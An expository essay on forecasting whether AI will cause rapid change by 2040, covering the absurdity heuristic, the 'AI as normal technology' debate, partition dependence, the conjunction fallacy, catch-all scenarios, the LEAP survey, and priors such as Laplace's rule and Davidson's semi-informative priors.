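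In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, quotes Yudkowsky's account but thinks nobody can do without the absurdity heuristic. He had made fun of a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader asked whether "that's absurd" was an argument. Alexander answered that all arguments end that way. If he showed that the building would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. If he checked their past projects, he would still be assuming that they had no secret construction technology. At some point he has to dismiss the next possibility as too silly to investigate.

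Forecasters can at least learn whether they tend to stop examining claims too early. If a third of the things they call 1% likely happen, they do. Alexander also suggests asking why a claim has come up. Nobody needs to investigate a guess that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058. But a government's decision to spend $500 billion on a plan needs an explanation, and Alexander's is a megalomaniac king with courtiers afraid to object. The same test applies to AI. Researchers and company founders predict rapid change, and a person who finds that absurd should be able to say why they predict it, which could be because they are advertising or because they know something. Alexander distrusts his own test here, because he thinks explaining away other people's beliefs by their motives always fails.

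### "Nothing ever happens"

"Nothing ever happens" is an internet slogan among people who expect every alarming prediction to prove wrong. Even Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, calls it a reasonable default for most questions on most days, since most predicted catastrophes do not happen. This is the best practical argument for penalising weird scenarios because it is based on the record of past predictions.

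But the record covers short periods, and it quickly becomes weaker evidence as the forecast period lengthens. Suppose that each year has a 2% chance of a major break with the past. A forecast that nothing will happen this year is right 98% of the time. A forecast that nothing will happen in the 14 years to the end of 2040 has a 75% chance of being right, and over 50 years the chance is 36%. If the yearly chance of a break is 5%, the one-year forecast is still right 95% of the time, but the chance of being right through 2040 falls to 49%. A long run of correct one-year forecasts is little help in distinguishing a 2% yearly chance from a 5% one.

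Zucker's main example of failure is Covid. On 31 January 2020 the news site Vox asked on Twitter whether the new virus would become a deadly pandemic, and answered no. A week later Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the same site, wrote that too little was known to reassure anyone, and that deaths could reach the tens of thousands. That figure was far too low, but it was better than the confident denials. The example is selected, because people rarely write essays about outbreaks that died away, and a reporter who had warned equally loudly about each of those would have a poor record. But it does show what goes wrong when people treat the lack of a precedent as evidence of safety and wait for proof.

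Piper said afterwards that she had told her family in early February to plan for quarantine. She had been more cautious in print because she didn't want to sound alarmist or get ahead of public health officials. Her case suggests that a scenario feels weird partly because talking about it is socially risky. Someone whose warning comes to nothing loses some credibility straight away, while everybody shares the harm from a missed disaster. People may then mistake "I would look foolish saying this" for "this is unlikely". Forecasters can check for this by asking whether they would give a different number if the forecast were anonymous.

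Kokotajlo said in June 2026 that whether a scenario sounds like science fiction is a poor guide to its probability. His forecasting record gives him some credibility. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most of what AI will do, call the technical predictions in his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* eerily accurate. They add that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and he has conceded this.

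People easily confuse detail with weirdness. *AI 2027* is a long story full of particular events, and each extra event makes the whole story less likely, as the literature on the conjunction fallacy explains. Its authors know this. In November 2025, three of them gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can, so their story was faster than they expected. But an equally detailed story about an uneventful 2040 would also be very unlikely. A forecaster who compares a vague scenario such as "AI spreads gradually" with a particular plot about runaway machines is penalising the plot for its detail, and should compare two broad scenarios instead.

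### Whether AI is a normal technology

In the 2040 question, gradual spread is the obvious candidate for the ordinary option. Its best-known defence is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean minor, and they object to treating AI as something like a separate species. The journalist Derek Thompson lists the sort of precedents they have in mind in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Railways produced financial bubbles, engines destroyed farm jobs while other jobs appeared, and coal mines were dangerous until regulation caught up. Thompson noted in May 2026 that US unemployment was still below 5%, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared.

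Narayanan and Kapoor expected the world of 2027 to look much like the world of 2025, even if AI systems kept improving rapidly. Their reasons are causal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that AI affects society when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Companies have to turn a model into products, users have to learn to work with them, and then organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage limits how fast this can happen, and a more capable model does not remove the limits on the later stages. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

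They decline to say what 2035 or 2045 will look like, because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. This is a serious gap for a forecaster with a 2040 question, because the strongest case for the ordinary option comes from people who do not claim to see that far ahead.

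The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* first attacks the argument about slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which offenders will commit further crimes, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project replies that this review covered the most cautious users, and that the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but professionals have adopted AI without waiting for their institutions. In one study, 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, and in another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. However, these figures count anyone who uses AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a 2024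 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI must learn slowly from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars needed two decades because safety limited how fast developers could gather experience on the road. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so progress was slow because the machines needed so much data, and that could change. But the project considers this secondary to its main claim, which is that within two to ten years AI systems will begin to improve AI systems, in a loop that makes today's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such a loop to produce superintelligence, because they think the obstacles lie outside the technology.

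In November 2025, writers from both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that greatly narrows the dispute. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if anyone develops and deploys such systems within a decade, the result will not be normal at all. They expected early 2029 to look basically like 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to make scientific discoveries independently. In mathematics, AI systems were making such discoveries independently before the end of 2026.

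Both camps accept, conditionally, that an ordinary option exists. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference talk, Narayanan (2026) says that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI improving itself. He adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), he still argued that past technologies are similar enough to provide a road map. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities. He argues that the burden of proof has moved to those who say it cannot. This changes the default assumption but leaves the date open, because the people who run things would still have to adopt a machine that could do every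 job.

A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, raises a different doubt. "Normal" seems the wrong word if Narayanan expects gradual progress, over several decades, to systems that can replace people in much of what they do. The joint statement supports this doubt, because in it Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI could automate most mental work in the long run, as machines automated most physical work. They do expect people to have plenty to do for at least 50 years, including controlling the AI. The pace and causes of their scenario are familiar, but the eventual outcome is much less so.

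A forecaster can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose they assign a 50% chance to gradual spread deserving no penalty and a 50% chance to all three scenarios deserving the same penalty. Gradual spread had a probability of 98% under the first assumption and 33% under the second, so the average is about 66%. It is still the most likely scenario, but the two kinds of rapid change now share about a third of the probability instead of 2%.

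### A rule for the penalty

A forecaster may penalise a scenario for weirdness if a rival on the same list resembles past experience more closely over the same period, and if the conditions behind that experience will probably last until the deadline. The size of the penalty should depend on how likely those conditions are to last. If the forecaster has already lowered the scenario's probability for the number of steps in its story or for slow adoption, the penalty should not count those doubts again.

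Forecasters can penalize rapid change heavily when the question is about next year, because a more ordinary scenario is a strong alternative and the conditions it depends on have little time to fail. The penalty has to be lighter for 2040. Its size depends on whether AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and whether slow institutions would still hold back the effects if they did. Forecasters can investigate both questions, and should do that instead of asking how much the scenario sounds like a film.

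Weirdness counts almost equally against two scenarios of rapid change, one where people are in control and one where they aren't. The fact that people have always controlled their machines hardly favours either scenario, because in both the machines outdo people at most mental work, which no past machine has done.

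## Dividing the future into scenarios

A forecaster who has no base rate and cannot rank the scenarios by how strange they are might give every answer to the 2040 question the same probability. With five answers, each gets 20%, so the two kinds of rapid change get 40% between them. If the forecaster lists rapid change as a single answer and leaves the question of control for later, there are four answers and rapid change gets 25%. If the forecaster keeps both kinds of rapid change and splits gradual spread into versions with and without mass unemployment, there are six answers and rapid change gets 33%. The probability of rapid change varies with the list, even though the forecaster knows the same things about AI in all three cases.

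Each of these lists is a partition: its items do not overlap and together cover every possibility. There is therefore no logical reason to prefer one list over another. The rule of giving each item the same probability is called the principle of indifference. Few forecasters would apply it openly to a question like this, but many drift towards it without noticing.

### How lists distort judgement

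In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked experts and novices how likely it was that each cause on a list explained a car's failure to start. The list named causes such as a dead battery and ended with "all other causes". The psychologists then removed some of the named causes and gave the shorter list to new people. All the probability given to the removed causes should have moved to "all other causes". As Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) recount in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, only part of it did, and people spread the rest over the causes still on the list.

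Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found a similar distortion among people who study such judgements professionally. They asked members of the Decision Analysis Society to assign probabilities to ranges for the society's size in five years. Half the members saw four ranges up to 1,000 and one above it, while the other half saw one range up to 1,000 and four above it. The median probability assigned to more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

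Fox and Clemen also asked business students where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. The students rated their knowledge of the American Nasdaq at 7 out of 10 and of the Jakarta index at 0. For each index, some students judged the probability of "4,000 or below" as one of four ranges. Other students saw it split into three of the four ranges, and Fox and Clemen added up the probabilities they gave for those three.

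| Event | Judged as one item | Judged as several items | Equal shares would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 12% | 27% | 20% and 80% |
| Nasdaq closes at 4,000 or below | 25% | 50% | 25% and 75% |
| Jakarta index closes at 4,000 or below | 25% | 75% | 25% and 75% |

For Jakarta, the typical student simply reported equal shares. Fox and Clemen's explanation is that people start by dividing the probability evenly over the items in front of them and then adjust too little for what they know. Psychologists call the result partition dependence. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, which looks for ways to reduce it, uses a model of this kind:

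judged probability = (1 − w) × own view + w × share of the items

Here "own view" is what the person would say if the list had no influence, and w is the weight of the list. Two differently drawn lists are enough to calculate both. For the society's membership, the judged probability rose by 15 percentage points when the share of the items rose by 60 points, so w is 0.25 and the members' own view is about 9%. For the Nasdaq w is 0.5, and for Jakarta it is 1, which means the students had no view of their own. These figures are rough because they compare the medians of different groups, but they suggest how heavily people rely on a list when they know little about the subject.

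The wording of a question can suggest a list of possibilities even when none is written down. Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked Chicago students for the chance that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, and the median answer was 30%. When they asked for the chance that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday, the median was 15%, close to one in seven. The first wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is hottest or that it isn't, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) describes a repeat of several of the pair's studies with 603 Americans. Most of the effects appeared again but were smaller, and two were indistinguishable from zero, so the direction of the bias is better established than its size.

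### Naming the parts

People may also give an item more probability when its description reminds them of what it contains. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but people usually give the longer, "unpacked" description a higher probability. Unpacking the alternatives lowers the probability people give the event in question.

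Tversky and Koehler tested whether detailed descriptions raise people's estimates only because people reasonably take them as a hint that the details matter. They told each person to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit gave no hint about family size, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

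Support theory also predicts that the probabilities people assign to an event and its opposite will add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals above and below 100%, so forecasts can be inconsistent even with only two scenarios.

It matters to a forecaster whether splitting up a scenario raises its probability by reminding people of possibilities or by giving each possibility its own line. Fox and Clemen asked for the probability that a school other than Wharton would next top a ranking of business schools. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within that one item did not raise its probability, presumably because everyone had already thought of them. Giving each school its own line did raise the total. The ways AI could stall are less familiar than the names of business schools, so reminders probably matter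 more there. A stall might follow from a shortage of money, electricity or chips, a war, a law, or methods that stop yielding improvements. A forecaster who thinks of only one of these may underestimate the probability of a stall, but one who estimates each separately and adds up the results may overestimate it. It is safer to write down all the causes and then give one probability for the whole.

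### When detail makes a story more convincing

Scenarios usually come as stories, which also makes people prone to the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging events A and B together to be more probable than B alone. The combination can never be more probable, because B happens every time the combination does.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people judge a detailed scenario more probable than a single event within it. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they questioned 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimate was 0.14%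 for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few high answers. Similarly, 245 students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake.

Each person in these experiments saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. A forecaster who reads a single detailed scenario also has nothing to compare it with, which makes the fallacy hard to notice. Tversky and Kahneman think that a plausible cause makes people consider how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that people then allow too little for the chance that it doesn't. The fallacy was weaker when the cause was obvious, probably because people thought of the cause even when it wasn't mentioned. Forecasters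 gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

One way people could lose control of AI by 2040 is that an AI company automates its own research, pulls far ahead of its rivals, and loses control of its systems by 2035, so that nobody can stop them in 2040. This scenario is easier to picture than the broader claim that people will have lost control of AI by 2040, but it can't be more likely, because the claim could also come true in other ways. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people tend to overrate the chance of an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, and underrate the chance of one that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. People may therefore overrate the chance of a scenario in which they keep control because governments, companies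 and engineers each do their part.

Counting cases helps people avoid rating a detailed description as more likely than a general one that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible because it is part of the first. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged in each group, the error rate fell to 25%, and it fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. A forecaster can similarly imagine 100 versions of 2040 and count those that fit each description. Imaginary futures are harder to count than men in a survey, but the exercise at least shows that the futures fitting the detailed description cannot outnumber those fitting the general one.

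### Tetlock's experts

Businesses pay consultants to guide them through imagined futures, partly to reduce overconfidence. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock describes testing this method on political experts, using scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open*. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for the Canadian outcomes added up to 158%. As the experts imagined paths such as Quebec leaving and Alberta then courting the United States, each path came to seem more likely, but they did not lower their probabilities for the others enough.

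The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because it raised the probabilities of events that never happened. Accuracy fell most among the experts Tetlock calls "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are usually his best forecasters. "Hedgehogs", who see the world through one big theory, dismissed the odd scenarios and lost less accuracy.

Caplan concludes that people can easily become too open-minded. The total of 158% is stronger evidence for this than the loss of accuracy, because the probabilities should add up to 100% whatever happens. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made people take its break-up more seriously was bound to make their forecasts less accurate, and the same exercise might have improved their forecasts if Quebec had left.

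Dividing every figure by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, so an outcome at 30% falls to 19%. This is a sensible minimum correction, but it leaves the ratios between the outcomes unchanged. If the probabilities of vivid scenarios were inflated more than those of dull ones, they are still too high after the division. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project still used scenarios, and taught some of its forecasters to imagine new futures, avoid overpredicting change, and check that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes did not add up to more than 100%.

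### The last item on the list

A list of scenarios that ends with "none of these" is complete by definition, but the forecaster still has to give that catch-all a probability. The car experiment suggests that most people will set it too low. They can't correct this by thinking harder about what the catch-all contains, because anything they think of becomes a named scenario.

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony argued that scientists who compare theories should include a catch-all hypothesis, to leave room for a theory that nobody has proposed yet. But a catch-all makes no definite predictions, so nobody can say how probable an observation would be if it were true, which Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a forecaster gives the four named answers 90% and "none of these" 10%, and then observes something that had a 20% chance under the named answers taken together. If the observation was impossible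 under the catch-all, the catch-all's probability drops to zero. If the observation was certain under the catch-all, its probability rises to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 36%. The forecaster has no good way to choose a value within that range.

The odds among the named answers don't depend on that choice. If gradual spread was twice as likely as a stall before the observation, and the observation fits both equally well, gradual spread is still twice as likely afterward. A forecaster can therefore report probabilities that assume one of the four named answers is right, and give the catch-all's probability separately as a rough figure or a range.

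The philosopher Kyle Stanford's work on unconceived alternatives gives a reason to leave more than a tiny probability for scenarios the forecaster hasn't listed. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted, and he draws several of his examples from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Critics reply that science now has far more people and better methods for finding alternatives. His examples also concern specific theories, while a forecaster can use much broader categories. "Rapid change" and "no rapid change" cover every possibility, although each can still include outcomes the forecaster hasn't thought of.

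A forecaster can also collect scenario lists that other people drew up 10 or 20 years ago on similar questions, and count how often the outcome matched nothing on the list. If 4 lists out of 20 missed, 20% is a reasonable starting figure for the catch-all. Someone who did not write the lists should judge the matches, using a rule fixed in advance, because a vague scenario can seem to fit almost anything once the outcome is known. The result is a base rate for scenario lists, not for AI, but it is better than a number chosen because it looks modest.

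### What 23% meant in the LEAP survey

The LEAP survey shows how easily people can misread a probability attached to a scenario. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer.

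In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely mirror the slow one, in which progress plateaus near current levels. That leaves 49% for the moderate scenario.

Critics objected that the experts had predicted vote shares rather than the probability of each scenario. The institute had asked them what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. One expert might be certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid", 49% "moderate" and 28% "slow", and so give "rapid" no chance of winning the vote. Another might be certain that the panel will be unanimous, and see a 23% chance that it will choose "rapid". If the second expert reports the average vote share they expect, both experts will answer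 23% for "rapid", so readers can't recover the probability of a scenario from that number alone.

The scenario that best matches the future may still match it poorly. By 2030, AI might outcompete every software engineer without having produced a cure for cancer, and panelists might still find "rapid" the closest of the three scenarios. The chance that everything in the rapid scenario comes true is therefore lower than the chance that it is the best match, and probably much lower, because it requires several achievements at once. The survey also had no option for other outcomes, so a panelist who thinks that none of the descriptions fits must still pick one.

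The institute accepted the criticism and now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The original question had an advantage, because a vote can settle which of three loosely described futures has arrived, which people might otherwise argue about indefinitely. But the experts' forecasts can't be used as probabilities for the 2040 question, even after someone has matched the scenarios to the five answers.

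### Drawing the list twice

Since nobody can find a list of scenarios that doesn't influence the forecast, a forecaster should use two lists and compare the results. The second should split scenarios that the first combines. Two of the five scenarios on the usual list for 2040 are kinds of rapid change. A good second list has only one: a stall, gradual spread with few job losses, gradual spread with many job losses, rapid change, and none of these. If each scenario were given equal probability, rapid change would get 40% on the first list and 20% on the second.

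The forecaster fills in the first list, checks that it adds up to 100%, and waits long enough to forget the exact figures before filling in the second. People who remember their first answers will make the second set agree, so it is even better if a colleague with similar views fills in the second list. Before comparing the totals, the forecaster should check that "rapid change" and "none of these" are defined the same way on both lists.

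Suppose rapid change gets 36% on the first list and 26% on the second. Its share of the items fell by 20 percentage points, from 40% to 20%, and its probability fell by 10, so the weight of the list, w, is 0.5. The formula then gives the forecaster's own view as (0.36 − 0.5 × 0.40) ÷ 0.5, or 32%. A single comparison is too noisy for these estimates to be exact, but a w of 0.5 suggests that half of the forecast comes from how the list divides the future.

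The forecaster then looks for reasons behind the gap. If the second list reminded the forecaster of a real obstacle to rapid change, such as laws that protect jobs, the forecaster should lower the first estimate toward the second. If a possibility gained probability only because it had its own line, the forecaster should merge the lines and estimate again. If neither explanation fits, the forecaster can report a range of 26% to 36%, along with both lists.

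## Setting starting probabilities

After listing the scenarios, forecasters need a prior for each one. Without frequencies, they can use a rule that turns what little they know into probabilities. The simplest rule, the principle of indifference, gives every scenario the same probability, so the result depends on the list. A forecaster might try to avoid this by spreading the probability over a measurable quantity, such as a length or a number of years, instead of a list.

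### Equal shares of what?

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If that is all anyone knows about the cubes, what is the chance that the next one has a side of 1 cm or less? As Schwarz explains in *Simplicity and indifference*, spreading probability evenly over length gives 1/2, because 1 cm is half of 2 cm. Spreading it evenly over volume gives 1/8, because a cube with a 1 cm side has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre and the largest cube has a volume of 8. Spreading it evenly over the area of a face gives 1/4.

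Forecasts about the speed of change have the same problem. If a forecaster knows only that AI will take between 5 and 50 years to spread through the economy, dividing the probability evenly over the number of years gives an 11% chance that it takes 10 years or less. The same range can be expressed as a speed of between 2% and 20% of the economy each year. Dividing the probability evenly over those speeds gives a 56% chance of the same outcome.

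Someone who saw workers setting the cube machine with a dial marked in centimetres would have some reason to prefer length. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, discusses a puzzle from the mathematician Richard von Mises with no such clue. A glass contains wine and water, with at least half as much water as wine and at most twice as much. Spreading probability evenly over the ratio of water to wine gives a two-thirds chance that there is more water, because the ratios from 1 to 2 make up two-thirds of the range from 1/2 to 2. Doing the same with the ratio of wine to water gives a two-thirds chance that there is more wine. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns one description into the other, so the forecaster has no reason to favour either.

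A partial remedy is to spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of the quantity, so that every doubling gets the same share. The chance of more water than wine is then 1/2, whichever ratio the forecaster uses. The chance that AI takes 10 years or less to spread is 30%, whether the forecaster works in years or in speed. This is a sensible default for a quantity whose scale is unknown, but it needs a lower limit above zero, which the cubes don't have.

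The remedy does not work in general either. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing probabilities that stay the same across equivalent descriptions of the problem. But the less a forecaster knows, the more descriptions are equivalent. Norton proves that when someone knows only that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, no set of probabilities stays the same across all the equivalent descriptions.

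### Maximum entropy and simplicity

Entropy measures how evenly probabilities are spread:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Under the maximum entropy rule, a forecaster chooses the most even probabilities that fit what they know. A forecaster who knows nothing again gives every answer an equal share. If they have good reason to give the two kinds of rapid change 15% between them, the rule assigns 7.5% to each and about 28% to each of the other three answers. Few people would give 28% to "none of these", but the rule uses only the information the forecaster puts in.

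The rule is more useful when those facts are solid. If a forecaster is confident that the average wait for an event is 50 years and knows nothing else, maximum entropy gives a 24% chance that it happens within 14 years. But someone still has to supply the average. For a continuous quantity, the result also depends on which measure the forecaster spreads the probability over, such as length or volume in the cube example.

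A simplicity prior favours hypotheses with shorter descriptions. In a common version, each extra binary digit in the shortest description halves the probability. This works well for choosing between possible laws or trends. "Computing gets cheaper at a steady rate" is simpler than "computing gets cheaper at a steady rate until 2031 and then stops", and a forecaster should want some evidence before believing in the stop. The prior is less suited to scenarios for society in 2040, because no short rule produces the state of a society and because the length of a description depends on the language. "Stall" is a single word in English, but describing everything that would have to happen for AI to stall might take a book.

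### Learning from failure

People have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and their failure so far is evidence about how hard the task is. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to use such evidence when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

Suppose that each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. Laplace treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the chance that n trials all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, this is

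∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the chance that n + 1 trials all fail is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1), the chance that the first n trials all fail, gives the chance that the next trial fails after n failures, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it succeeds is therefore 1/(n + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. The same method gives m/(n + m + 1) as the chance of at least one success in m more trials.

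By the end of 2026, AI researchers had tried for 70 years to build human-level AI without success. Laplace's rule therefore gives it a 1 in 72 chance of arriving in 2027 and a 14 in 85 chance, or 16.5%, of arriving in the 14 years from 2027 through 2040.

Davidson (2021) argues in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, that the rule starts out far too optimistic. It would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within their first ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have rejected those figures. They also depend on the length of a trial, since using monthly instead of yearly trials raises the 91% to 99%. After 70 years of failure, the length hardly matters, and the chance of success by 2040 is 16.7% with monthly trials and 16.5% with yearly ones, but some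 of the initial optimism remains.

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, f. Laplace's rule gives the same results as if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. Davidson keeps the one imaginary success but allows any number of imaginary failures, b. The first trial then succeeds with probability f = 1/(1 + b), so b = 1/f − 1. After n real failures, the chance that the next m trials all fail is

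(b + n)/(b + n + 1) × (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2) × … × (b + n + m − 1)/(b + n + m)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (b + n)/(b + n + m). Subtracting this from 1 gives

chance of success within m more trials = m/(b + n + m)

With f = 1/2, b is 1 and the formula is Laplace's. With f = 1/300, b is 299 and the chance of human-level AI by 2040 is 14/383, or 3.7%. The number b is also how many trials a forecaster would expect, at the outset, to need for an even chance of success.

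To choose f, Davidson looked at several reference classes. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. After he roughly adjusted for having picked only successes, this suggested 1/300. Because inventions that transformed work and society have been so rare, he put the annual chance of one like human-level AI below 1/130. Unsolved mathematical conjectures each had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson considers all these arguments weak. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and calls the result "semi-informative" because the reference classes provide some information about f, but not much.

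### When the trying began

The forecaster also has to decide when the trials began. One could start in 1956, or in 2012, when the approach behind today's AI systems took off. Someone could even argue that people have always wanted to get out of work, and count from the first humans about 300,000 years ago. These are the resulting chances of human-level AI by 2040:

| Chance of success in the first year | Starting in 2012 | Starting in 1956 | Starting 300,000 years ago |
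|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 48% | 16.5% | 0.005% |
| 1/100 | 11% | 7.7% | 0.005% |
| 1/300 | 4.3% | 3.7% | 0.005% |
| 1/1000 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 0.005% |

Under Laplace's rule, the start date changes the answer by a factor of about 10,000. The rule doesn't account for how hard the task is, so its answer depends entirely on how many failures the forecaster counts. With f at 1/300, choosing between 1956 and 2012 makes little difference, because someone who always expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure.

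This also weakens the popular argument that human-level AI is unlikely because researchers have promised it for 70 years and always failed. If f is 1/300, those 70 failures lower the chance for the next year only to 1/370. A forecaster who gives human-level AI a 1% chance by 2040 must have thought it extremely hard to begin with.

The last column gives a year of hunting and gathering the same weight as a year of computer science. Davidson corrects for this by giving less weight to years in which less happened, as measured by population, economic growth or technological progress. Depending on the measure, the roughly 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 amount to between 139 and 220 modern ones. Adding 168 trials, the figure based on population, lowers the Laplace estimate for 2040 from 16.5% to 5.5%, and the estimate with f at 1/300 from 3.7% to 2.5%. With this weighting, a very early start lowers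 the estimate by a modest amount.

Laplace's rule also underlies the common guess that something will last about as long again as it already has. After n failures, the rule gives a chance of close to one half that a success will occur in the next n trials. Davidson's counterexample is a building that has stood for a month. Nobody expects it to be gone in another month, because other buildings last for decades.

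### Davidson's estimates from 2021

A year may be the wrong unit, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956, with far more powerful computers. Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in all the research effort so far, and as a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. These were his estimates in 2021 of the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2036:

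| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The estimates rise because both inputs were growing fast, so the years before 2036 contain many trials. Davidson assumed that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general. For computing power, he assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost between $100 million and $100 billion, and the two ends of that range give quite different results.

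He combined the three definitions, added a 10% chance that human-level AI is impossible, and shifted weight away from versions under which success before 2021 was likely. This gave an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

Davidson also calculated that the figure for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if nobody had built human-level AI by the end of 2025. Nobody had, by his demanding definition, which requires a system to do virtually any mental task as well as any person and at no greater cost. So his prior for 2036 fell during five years in which AI systems improved enormously, because the model depends only on whether researchers have reached the goal, not on how close they are. Davidson designed it that way to give forecasters a starting point to which they could add evidence about progress. Anyone who quotes the 8% as a forecast is leaving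 out most of what people know about AI.

Davidson's assumption that every trial has the same chance of success is also unrealistic, since human-level AI probably needed several breakthroughs and was less likely in 1957 than in 1970. He tested versions in which researchers must achieve several separate things. When he kept the chance of success in the first century the same, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to between 5.4% and 6.9%. Changing f from 1/100 to 1/1000 changes the estimate much more.

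### Whether the present is special

Karnofsky's view that people today live at the start of the galaxy's settlement raised a doubt that Davidson's model doesn't address. Why should ours be the decisive century, out of all those in which people will live? The philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought it might be, called the present "the hinge of history".

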